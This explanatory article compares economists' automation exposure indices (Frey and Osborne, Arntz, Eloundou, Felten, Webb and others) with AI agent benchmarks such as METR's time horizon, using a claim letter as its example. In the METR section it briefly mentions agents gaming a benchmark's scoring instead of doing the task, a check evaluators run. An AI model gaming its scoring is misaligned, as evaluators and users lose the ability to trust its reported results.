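# Automation exposure indices and AI agent benchmarks: do they agree on which work resists AI?

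## What exposure indices and agent benchmarks measure

Automation exposure indices and AI agent benchmarks are two ways of estimating which work AI can do. Economists build the indices by splitting each occupation into tasks, judging how far AI could perform or speed up each task, and combining the judgments into one score for the occupation. AI evaluators build the benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an AI system has succeeded.

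Both groups have also listed what makes work hard for machines. Economists have pointed to features such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. Evaluators, who watch AI systems fail, point to long tasks, missing context that a human worker would have, and a lack of feedback when the system makes a mistake. Do the two lists pick out the same work, and which better forecasts displacement, meaning workers who lose their jobs or are not hired because AI does the work? Answering these questions requires knowing what each kind of score measures, since readers easily mistake either for a forecast of job loss.

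### Occupations as lists of tasks

An occupation is a category of jobs, such as nurse or claims clerk, and a task is one activity within an occupation, such as proofreading a contract. Most research on AI and American jobs takes its tasks from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work in depth and found that 16 used O\*NET data.

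The database has profiles of more than 900 occupations and over 19,000 task statements, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. Each statement describes, in a sentence or so, something that people in the occupation do. The database also has broader descriptions that several occupations can share, at three levels: more than 2,000 "detailed work activities", 325 intermediate ones and 41 general ones. Broader descriptions leave out more detail about how the work is done. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an early study of which work language models could speed up, gives the example of casino cage workers and online merchants, who share the activity of executing financial transactions. The cage worker does it in person, with some physical handling, and the merchant does it entirely on a computer.

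People who hold the job, or sometimes occupational experts, rate each task in a profile for its importance on a scale from 1 to 5, its relevance to the job, and how often it comes up. O\*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* classes a task as "core" if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more, and as "supplemental" otherwise. This rule matters most for the indices. Abilities and skills have separate ratings for importance and level. Speaking is important to both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need it at level 70 out of 100 and paralegals at level 54. The profile also describes work context, which covers conditions such as time pressure or contact with customers. Work context has 57 elements, and O\*NET's *What's New?* announced in September 2026 that a future release will raise the number to 81, with additions such as remote work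 and electronic monitoring.

This section uses drafting an insurance claim letter as its example of a task. O\*NET OnLine's *Correspondence Clerks* lists a task of composing letters in reply to correspondence about damage claims, among other matters. One of the 26 tasks in its *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks* is corresponding with the policyholder or agent to get information or report changes to an account. Both profiles include the detailed work activity "prepare business correspondence".

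### From task scores to an occupation score

Most builders of an exposure index score the tasks first. Human raters, or a language model that stands in for them, read each statement and apply a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. Under the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality. The occupation's score is then a weighted average,

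$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of task $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Eloundou and colleagues give each core task twice the weight of a supplemental one. Take an invented occupation with four core tasks and two supplemental ones. The weights add up to 10. If AI could halve the time for two of the core tasks and one of the supplemental tasks, the occupation scores (2 + 2 + 1)/10, or 0.5.

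Some researchers score occupations by ability instead. They ask raters how closely AI applications such as image recognition relate to each human ability in O\*NET, then take a weighted average over the abilities each occupation requires.

An average loses information whichever route one takes. An occupation in which AI does half the tasks very well and cannot touch the others can get the same score as one in which AI is of middling help with everything. The weights matter too. Eloundou and colleagues left O\*NET's finer importance ratings out of their main scores, and barbers came out with fairly high exposure, a result they call curious. Presumably the office chores on the barber's list counted for nearly as much as the haircuts. (Using the importance ratings did not change their overall findings much.)

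Splitting a job into tasks may also leave out part of the job. Eloundou and colleagues concede that competent work may need tacit skills that no task statement mentions, and that their analysis would be largely invalid if the split misrepresented how people work. Putka and colleagues, drawing on industrial psychology, argue that doing a job well includes things outside the task list, such as helping coworkers, and they expect AI to affect these far less than it affects tasks. If they are right, scores based only on tasks overstate how much of a job AI could take over.

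### Help, unaided work, adoption and displacement

Suppose a clerk at an insurer spends much of the day on claim letters. AI might draft letters for the clerk to correct and send, or it might do the whole task alone, from reading the claim file to sending the letter. Whether the insurer adopts AI for letters is a separate question, as is whether any clerk loses a job over it. People who write about AI and work often move between these four questions without distinguishing them.

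An exposure score measures whether AI can help a person do a task, not whether it can do the task alone. *GPTs are GPTs* defines exposure by the time a *human* needs, and describes it as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". In practice, help and unaided work overlap somewhat. When the team labeled tasks themselves, they found that the 50% threshold matched quite closely whether the software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. A high score therefore often suggests that AI could do most of the work alone, but the raters judged from task descriptions and did not try the software on each task. Other researchers separate the two, calling them "augmentation" and "automation". The Pew-style question deliberately combines them by asking whether AI may replace *or* aid an activity.

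Eloundou and colleagues say that whether a task is automated depends on social, economic and regulatory factors as well as technical feasibility. Their human raters and the language model both tended to have trouble rating meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before AI saved any time, and decisions for which a rule or norm calls for human oversight. The claim letter may well fall into the second group, since one of the correspondence clerk's tasks in O\*NET is to submit the finished letter to an authorized official for signature. An insurer could keep that step even if AI drafts became very good.

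Exposure scores do not measure displacement. An insurer whose letters take half the time might employ fewer clerks, or it might keep them and answer the telephone faster or take on more customers. The outcome depends on how many claims come in, what the software costs and what else the clerks do, and the score includes none of these. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls exposure scores conjecture rather than measurement. It adds that most studies linking the scores to employment cannot separate AI's effects from everything else that affects the economy.

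### Agents, benchmarks and the time horizon

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Evaluators benchmark an agent by giving it instructions, files and tools, letting it work alone, and grading the result without first correcting small errors. On many benchmarks a program checks the result, for instance by running the code the agent wrote. On others, people compare the work with a professional's.

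METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff run an agent six times on each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. They then look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the task, and several people review the suspicious ones before the results count.

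From these runs METR computes a time horizon: the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. The calculation starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. (Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates.) Then it fits a curve for each agent that relates the probability of success $p$ to the human time $t$. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the time, which one can write as

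$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\ln t$$

with $a$ and $b$ estimated from the agent's record. When $p$ is one half the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $t = e^{a/b}$. For an 80% horizon the left side is $\ln 4$, which gives a shorter time.

The name "time horizon" misleads people. According to a METR (2026) note by one of the measure's main authors, it is the amount of human labor an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, not the length of time an AI can work independently. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. In METR's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks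 of similar length evidently differ in some other way that strongly affects whether an agent succeeds.

Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon don't correspond to equal increases in task difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

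The tasks behind the horizon come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by orders of magnitude. The tasks are also self-contained, so someone with no background on the project can do them. METR compares AI with a new hire or a freelancer, and warns that an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a day's work of an experienced employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the set.

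### One letter, two questions

A rater for an exposure index sees the claim letter as a one-line description and judges whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the clerk's time at equal quality. Eloundou and colleagues count quality as equal if the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped. Most raters would presumably say yes for a routine letter. Each judgment takes perhaps a minute, so a small team can cover every occupation in the country.

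To test an agent on writing a letter about an insurance claim, an evaluator would have to give it a particular claim, with the policy, the customer's message, the repair estimate and the insurer's instructions. The evaluator would also need a rule for what counts as an acceptable letter, including the right amount and the right clause of the policy. A fluent letter with the wrong deductible would fail. The benchmark would measure whether the agent writes an acceptable letter without help, and the result would apply to the cases the evaluator built.

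An exposure index and an agent benchmark can lead to different conclusions about the same software writing the same letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk needs 20 minutes to write a letter from scratch and 4 minutes to check an AI draft, and that the clerk catches every bad draft and rewrites it in full. If a share $q$ of the drafts are bad, the average letter takes $4 + 20q$ minutes, which is at most half the original time when $q$ is at most 0.3. The task would therefore count as "exposed" even if the software got three letters in ten wrong. An agent with the same failure rate would score 70% on a benchmark, and an insurer that sent its letters unchecked would send three bad ones in every ten.

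This calculation depends heavily on the checking time. If checking a draft takes 10 minutes because the clerk has to reread the whole file, the total time falls to half only if every draft is flawless. Verifiability, or how easily and reliably someone can check whether a task was done well, therefore affects both how much AI helps a person and whether anyone can trust it to work alone.

The claim letter also shows how the two lists of hard features can lead to different judgments of the same task. Someone using the economists' list would find little in the letter to stop a machine, because manual dexterity and originality are absent from the main abilities on both clerks' profiles and persuasion is absent from the skills. An evaluator would count the letter's short length in the agent's favor but worry that the file is incomplete. In the O\*NET survey, 83% of claims clerks said they use the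 telephone every day, and a clerk may know from a call that the customer has already sent the photographs even if the file doesn't mention it. If the letter cites the wrong clause, the mistake may also go unnoticed until the customer complains weeks later.

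## Expert judgment before language models

An older theory held that computers could take over work people knew how to write down as rules, and very little else. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University amended it with a list of features that make work hard to automate. Someone using the list to assess a claims clerk's job would check whether it requires dexterity, originality or persuasion.

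### Rules people can and cannot state

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, gave the older theory its standard form. They call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their simplest case is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched on cards. Modern computers are much faster, but a programmer still has to specify in advance what the machine should do in every contingency. Programmers can do this for tasks such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, keeping records or adding up figures.

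Other work resists automation because nobody can write a program to do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", noting that a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar does not make anyone a driver. In 2003, Autor and colleagues applied this idea to machines. They classified driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check as nonroutine because most adults could do both easily, but no one could yet state the rules they followed.

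Splitting work into manual and cognitive, as well as routine and nonroutine, gives four groups, with a prediction for each. Computers would largely replace people in routine cognitive work, such as record-keeping, and in routine manual work, such as sorting or repetitive assembly. They would have little effect on nonroutine manual work, such as cleaning buildings or driving trucks. They would make people more productive in nonroutine cognitive work, such as medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing others.

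The last prediction follows from a small model of production,

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$$

where $Q$ is output, $L_R$ routine labor, $L_N$ nonroutine labor, $C$ computer capital, and $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine workers appear in the same bracket, so either can stand in for the other, and as computers get cheaper the pay for routine work falls with their price. An extra unit of nonroutine labor adds $\beta\left((L_R + C)/L_N\right)^{1-\beta}$ to output, which grows as $C$ grows. A lawyer with a better search engine does better legal research. On this theory, then, people whose work resists the machine gain from it.

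Autor and colleagues tested the theory using job descriptions from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O\*NET's predecessor, matched to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. On a scale where the 1960 average is the 50th percentile, nonroutine interactive work rose to the 62nd percentile by 1998 and routine cognitive work fell to the 44th. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerized fastest. Their link with computers was weak in the 1960s, before most firms had computers.

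They also hedged, writing that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers. A footnote mentions neural networks, software that recognizes patterns without being given the rules, as a technology that had so far mattered little.

### Three bottlenecks

By 2013, driving and reading handwriting no longer worked as stock examples of tasks computers couldn't do. Google had announced in October 2010 that it had several Toyota Priuses driving themselves, and software could read handwriting. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) explained that with enough data, a programmer no longer needs to know the rules for doing a task. Thousands of handwriting samples, each with its correct reading, cover the many styles a program has to handle, and programmers can use them to check at once whether it is improving. Frey and Osborne concluded that engineers could already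 automate almost any task for which they could gather enough data, except for three kinds of task, which they called "engineering bottlenecks".

*Perception and manipulation* covers finding and handling objects in messy surroundings. Robots of the time could recognize simple shapes but had trouble picking out an object in a cluttered room, gripping irregular objects, and detecting and recovering from a drop. Homes are therefore harder for robots to work in than warehouses. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the surroundings, as the robot maker Kiva Systems did when it put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could always determine their location.

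*Creative intelligence* is the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are new and valuable. Programs could easily produce new things, and were already composing music and drawing pictures that galleries exhibited. Making the results valuable is harder, because a programmer would have to state what makes a joke or a theory good, and people disagree about that and change their minds over time.

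*Social intelligence* covers negotiation, persuasion and care. Computers could barely recognize emotions in real time, let alone respond sensibly to them. Even in plain text, no program had convinced the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for humanlike chat software, that it was human. Frey and Osborne attributed this to programs lacking the common sense that people have but find hard to articulate.

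The creative and social bottlenecks also rest on Polanyi's argument. People cannot state their standards of value or their background knowledge, just as they cannot state how they steer a car. In hindsight, the weakness is that data had already made up for the unstated rules of driving, and Frey and Osborne gave no strong reason why it could never do the same for unstated common sense. They did limit their forecast to "the next decade or two", and evidence on today's systems is needed to judge whether the bottlenecks still hold.

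### From 70 labels to 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne needed a number for each occupation, and they got it in five steps.

Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations 1 for automatable or 0 for not. They did this at a workshop in Oxford's engineering department, where they and a group of machine learning researchers read each occupation's O\*NET task list and job description. They asked whether people could specify the job's tasks well enough, "conditional on the availability of big data", for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them. An occupation got a 1 only if the group thought *all* its tasks were automatable, and Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. According to Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, 37 of the 70 got a 1.

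Next they chose nine O\*NET variables to represent the three bottlenecks. Eight are ratings of the *level* an occupation requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is a low level, packing oranges quickly is a medium one, and performing open-heart surgery is a high one. The ninth, cramped work space, measures how often a job requires people to work in awkward positions. The table gives each variable's average among the occupations that were later classified as low, medium and high risk.

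| Bottleneck | O\*NET variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space, awkward positions | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
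| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

The third step was to train a classifier, a program that learns from the labeled occupations how to label others. It gives each occupation a hidden "automatability" value $f$, which depends on the nine variables $x$, and turns it into a probability:

$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x)}}$$

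Frey and Osborne modeled $f$ with a Gaussian process, which assumes that occupations with similar values of the nine variables have similar values of $f$. An unlabeled occupation therefore takes its score mostly from the labeled ones it resembles, and one that resembles none of them gets a probability near one half. In an ordinary logistic regression, $f$ would be a weighted sum of the variables. A Gaussian process does not fix a formula for $f$, so it can let one variable matter only when another is high, which a weighted sum cannot do.

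Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Its average AUC was 0.894, against 0.827 for the logistic regression. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The workshop's judgments therefore follow a pattern in the nine variables, but the test can't show that they were right, because it compares the classifier with the same people's labels. Frey and Osborne treat those labels as noisy guesses at a truth that nobody can observe until an occupation has been computerized.

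Frey and Osborne then trained the classifier on all 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, including the original 70 in case some labels were wrong. They called occupations with a probability of 0.7 or above "high risk". These accounted for 47% of US employment in 2010, while medium-risk occupations accounted for 19% and low-risk ones for 33%.

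The high-risk group included most transport, logistics, office and factory workers, and many people in sales, services and construction. Managers, teachers, health professionals, engineers, scientists and artists were mostly at low risk. Paralegals were at high risk, but the lawyers they assist were at low risk. Average pay and education fell steeply as the probability of automation rose.

### What the 47% leaves out

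Frey and Osborne made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their 47% figure concerns what equipment could do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they did not count new jobs. They also ignored cases in which a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and frees time for the rest. But they wrote that their probabilities could serve as a rough timeline and that high-probability occupations were likely to be automated "relatively soon", which gave some support to readers who took the 47% as a forecast.

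Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, accept that the number concerns technical potential but still think it is unreliable. They mainly criticize the workshop's labels, such as the one marking accountants and auditors as fully automatable. O\*NET's 17 tasks for that occupation include interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and developing record-keeping systems. Coelli and Borland also argue that AI cannot replace interpretation, but this objection is weaker now that language models routinely interpret documents. The interviews and meetings are a stronger objection, because the workshop's rule was that every task in an occupation had to be automatable.

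Coelli and Borland also object that the phrase about big data required the workshop group to assume that the information a job needs is already available. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations that they class as nonroutine and the workshop marked automatable, 12 score average or above on O\*NET's measure of "getting information". Claims adjusters are among the 13. Much of an adjuster's job is finding out what happened to the car or the roof, which the workshop's question left out. This seems the most serious criticism of the labels because it affects a whole class of jobs, and it is similar to evaluators' worry about incomplete files for the claim letter.

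The labels also draw a good deal on the older theory. Coelli and Borland class 20 of the 70 occupations as routine, including drivers, whom Autor and colleagues would have called nonroutine. The workshop marked all of these automatable except plumbers, but only 18 of the 50 nonroutine occupations. When Coelli and Borland compared the scores with job changes from 2013 to 2018, they found that the scores explained nothing beyond what the routine classification already did.

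Perception and manipulation, one of the method's three bottlenecks to automation, did little to protect occupations in the scores. If they block automation, low-risk occupations should need more dexterity, but in the table above manual dexterity averages 22 in the low-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group. Coelli and Borland found no relation between dexterity and the labels among the 70 labeled occupations, but across all occupations more dexterity went with more risk. They attribute this mainly to the labels, because simpler classifiers gave a similar result. Jobs that use the hands also tend to need less negotiation and originality, and the classifier seems to have picked up on that. A true bottleneck would protect a job whatever the values of the other eight variables, and Coelli and Borland could not tell whether the method allows for this.

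The share of workers at high risk also depends on the cut-off, and Coelli and Borland put it at 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with a cut-off of 0.9. Frey and Osborne took the scarcity of middling probabilities as a sign that automation would come in two waves with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think the scarcity far more likely comes from the type of method used, which would push most scores toward 0 or 1 anyway when trained on labels split about evenly between the two.

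Individual scores can also look odd. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, split each occupation's probability among its tasks, requiring that tasks O\*NET lists as related get similar values. This let them leave out an occupation and predict its probability from related occupations. For more than half of the occupations, the prediction came within 20 percentage points of Frey and Osborne's figure. For compensation and benefits managers, however, it was 9%, while Frey and Osborne had 96%. For first-line supervisors of production workers it was 83%, while Frey and Osborne had 1.6%, and in that case Brandes and Wattenhofer thought the true value lay somewhere between. Their own method also gives odd results, rating a judge's task of writing decisions on cases as fully automatable and the task of researching legal issues and writing opinions as not automatable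 at all.

### From 47% to 9%

Giving a whole occupation one label means assuming that everyone in it does the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) dropped that assumption in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* and estimated that 9% of US jobs were automatable. Their estimates for OECD countries ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

Arntz and colleagues reused Frey and Osborne's probabilities, matching them to American workers in PIAAC, an international survey in which people report the tasks they do in their own jobs. The survey gives only broad occupation codes, so each worker matched several probabilities. Arntz and colleagues estimated how the probabilities vary with workers' tasks, education, pay and other characteristics, and used the estimates to predict a value for every worker. They then gave more weight to the matched probabilities closest to each worker's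 prediction, and repeated these steps until the weights settled. The 9% is the share of workers whose predicted value is at least 0.7. They applied the same estimates to workers abroad to get the figures for other countries.

Arntz and colleagues argue that the fall occurs because people in "risky" occupations do a lot of work that is hard to automate. Frey and Osborne give bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability is 92% and the share is 4%. These figures give the explanation some support but don't settle it, because a bookkeeper may meet colleagues mainly to discuss the books, and those meetings would disappear if the bookkeeping were automated.

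Part of the fall from 47% to 9% comes from averaging within broad occupation groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an occupation code covers two jobs of equal size, one with an automation probability of 0.95 and the other of 0.05, and that the survey answers barely distinguish their workers. The prediction for everyone will be near 0.5, so the share above 0.7 drops from a half to zero without any new information about how tasks differ between workers. Coelli and Borland think that this averaging, across the survey's 39 occupation groups, accounts for most of the gap. In their later *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Arntz and colleagues report that the occupation-based method gives 38% and their own gives 9%. So the drop from 47% to 38% has nothing to do with workers' tasks, and it is unclear how much of the remaining 29-point drop does.

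A later OECD study put the share at 14%, with a further 32% of jobs at a risk of between 50 and 70%, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's summary *Automation and the future of work*. Frey complained to the *New Statesman* that the OECD had not published enough to show that variation within occupations explains why its estimates differ from the Oxford ones. His complaint seems fair. Still, jobs with the same title do differ, and Arntz and colleagues were right to want a measure that reflects this. But their 9% estimate carries over every mistake in the 70 labels, so it is not an independent check on the 47%.

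### Measures that replaced the yes-or-no label

Three later teams did away with the question of whether a machine could do an entire job.

In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) scored work for "suitability for machine learning". They used O\*NET's detailed work activities, which are descriptions shared across occupations, such as "prepare business correspondence". Crowd workers, people paid online for small jobs, rated each activity from 1 to 5 on a series of statements about what machine learning needs. An activity's score is the average of its ratings, and an occupation's score is the average over its activities and tasks, weighted by importance.

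The statements came from a 2017 article by Brynjolfsson and Mitchell. Work scores low if its inputs and outputs are ill-defined, if little digital data about it exists, or if nobody gets clear feedback on whether the result was good. It also scores low if it requires long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge or common sense, if someone must explain the decision, if errors are intolerable, or if it requires special dexterity or mobility. Only dexterity and common sense were also among the bottlenecks. Feedback, long reasoning and background knowledge are much closer to what evaluators now report about AI agents.

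Massage therapists ranked as least suitable and concierges among the most, although the Oxford workshop had labelled concierges not automatable. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but very few consisted entirely of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that firms would have to rearrange jobs, moving tasks between people and machines, to get much out of the technology.

*Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) scores occupations by the abilities they require. For its AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) measure, crowd workers linked ten AI applications, including translation and language modeling, to O\*NET's 52 abilities. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten links, and an occupation's exposure is the average across abilities, weighted by each ability's importance to the job and the level required. Physical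 abilities such as strength, stamina and coordination score low because none of the ten applications has much to do with them. Dancers, fitness trainers and workers who set steel reinforcing bars are among the least exposed, and actuaries and financial examiners are among the most. Felten and colleagues take no position on whether exposure helps workers or replaces them.

Webb (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured exposure using patents, without asking anyone to judge how difficult tasks are. Webb extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and from O\*NET's task descriptions. A task scores high if its pairs are common in the patents, and an occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores. Work that AI patents seldom cover scores low, including much hands-on work and work with people.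 Animal caretakers, food preparation workers and mail carriers score near the bottom. Patents show where inventors are putting their effort but not whether the inventions work, and a field in which people rarely file patents will look safe regardless of what the software can do.

Webb ran the same procedure on patents for robots and for ordinary software, and found that low-skilled work was most exposed to robots, middle-skilled work to software, and highly skilled work to AI. Felten and colleagues' ranking also tends to place highly skilled work among the more exposed to AI. In 2013, a degree and a good salary had been the best signs that a job was safe from automation. By 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, two of the leading measures linked them to greater exposure instead.

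The table sets the measures side by side, with the features that each team's method treats as resistant.

| Measure | What goes in | Features that resist | Who ends up safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine-task theory (Autor and colleagues) | Job descriptions, sorted by whether people can state the rules | Problem-solving, complex communication, adapting to surroundings | Managers and professionals, who gain; cleaners and truck drivers see little change |
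| Computerization probability (Frey and Osborne) | 70 expert labels and nine O\*NET variables | Originality, fine arts, negotiation, persuasion, social perceptiveness, care; dexterity in theory only | Managers, teachers, health professionals, engineers, scientists |
| Job-level risk (Arntz and colleagues) | Frey and Osborne's probabilities and workers' reports of their own tasks | Cooperating with colleagues, influencing others, high educational requirements | Highly educated and well-paid workers |
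| Suitability for machine learning (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Crowd ratings of work activities | Unclear goals or feedback, scarce data, long reasoning, low tolerance for error, dexterity | Massage therapists |
| AIOE (Felten and colleagues) | Crowd ratings linking ten AI applications to 52 abilities | Strength, stamina, coordination | Dancers, fitness trainers, reinforcing-bar workers |
| Patent overlap (Webb) | Text of AI patents and of task descriptions | Hands-on and interpersonal work that inventors seldom patent | Animal caretakers, food preparation workers, mail carriers |

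## Scoring rubrics for language models and agents

The measures in the table above all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most later teams have scored tasks with a rubric written for language models, and most have also had a language model apply it. Researchers can now build an index by running one prompt about 18,000 times instead of convening a workshop of experts or paying a crowd of raters. They have therefore built many indices, which often disagree.

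### Halving the time a task takes

Eloundou and colleagues wrote the rubric from which most of these teams started. Raters put each O\*NET task in one of three classes:

- E0, no exposure: a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a person using the model through a plain chat window can do the task in half the time or less, at equal quality.
- E2, exposure with added software: the chat window is not enough, but developers could build software on top of the model that would halve the time.

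Drafting a routine claim letter is probably E1, since a clerk can paste in the facts and ask for a draft. Recording a change to a policyholder's account is more likely E2, because the model would need a connection to the insurer's system. A task can be E2 even if the software it needs does not exist yet.

An occupation's score depends on how much credit E2 tasks get. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the weighted shares of its tasks in E1 and E2, then

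$$E = e_1 + \delta\, e_2$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Take an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0. It scores 0.3 if $\delta$ is 0, 0.5 if $\delta$ is 0.5, and 0.7 if $\delta$ is 1. Eloundou and colleagues publish all three versions and use $\delta = 0.5$, which they call beta, for their main results. They chose one half to reflect the extra investment that new software requires, and did not estimate it from data.

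In their human ratings, 15% of tasks were E1. The average task scored 0.31 with half credit for E2 and 0.47 with full credit. With half credit, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. Survey researchers, writers and translators scored near the top, all above 80%. Occupations that require almost no preparation, such as dishwashing and floor sanding, averaged 0.06, compared with 0.47 for those that usually require a bachelor's degree. Jobs that rely on writing and programming tended to score high, while those that rely on science and critical thinking tended to score low.

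Most of the human raters were contractors who had reviewed language model outputs for OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked. The raters knew the models well but were familiar with few of the occupations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the judgments. They also acknowledge that raters mostly did not know which occupations shared a given work activity.

They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and set it high partly because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' guesses. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) lowers the threshold to 25% and counts only savings beyond what existing tools already provide. It also has the models spread each task's probability across the classes, because an activity such as solving problems may suit AI only in part. On this measure, 94% of British jobs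 in 2023/24 had some exposure, but only 13% scored above 0.5.

### Credit for software that does not exist yet

The choice of $\delta$ changes the number of exposed workers more than almost anything else. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, re-rated every O\*NET task with seven smaller language models that anyone can download. They updated the rubric for 2026 to assume a chatbot that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software but cannot access a company's internal systems. Each model received news and research passages about the task and some facts about working conditions. It then split the task into two to five parts and labelled the whole task according to the part that takes most of the time.

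Six of the seven models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did in 2023. The new models put between 12% and 24% of all tasks in the group that needs extra software or image tools, compared with 41% for GPT-4. The table shows how many American workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5 as the credit for these tasks rises. For the last column, Mouchel and colleagues weighted the seven models to fit records of which tasks people bring to Anthropic's Claude.

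| Credit for E2 ($\delta$) | GPT-4's 2023 labels | Seven models, equal weights | Seven models, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With GPT-4's task labels held fixed, the exposed share of the workforce ranges from about 4% to about 57% depending on the choice of $\delta$. That choice also determines whether the newer ratings give more or fewer exposed workers than the old ones.

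Mouchel and colleagues call the choice of $\delta$ a value judgment that no data can settle, which seems a little too strong. The right credit for unbuilt software is close to zero when estimating what workers can speed up today. It should be much higher when estimating what they could speed up in ten years, and evidence on how quickly companies build such software would help to set it. But Mouchel and colleagues are right that someone has to pick the date, and people who quote exposure figures rarely mention one.

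Some individual scores also changed a lot. In the version fitted to Claude use, with $\delta$ at 0.5, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. Pediatricians and court reporters work with people in real time, and a task scores lower under the new rubric if most of its time goes to something AI cannot speed up.

The share of workers in occupations with exposure scores above 0.5 fell from 4.7% to 0.5% among the lowest-paid fifth and rose from 34% to 38% among the highest-paid fifth. Much of this change comes from the fitting, since Claude's users do mostly knowledge work. A government that used this version to direct retraining money to "exposed" workers would therefore spend more of it on the well paid.

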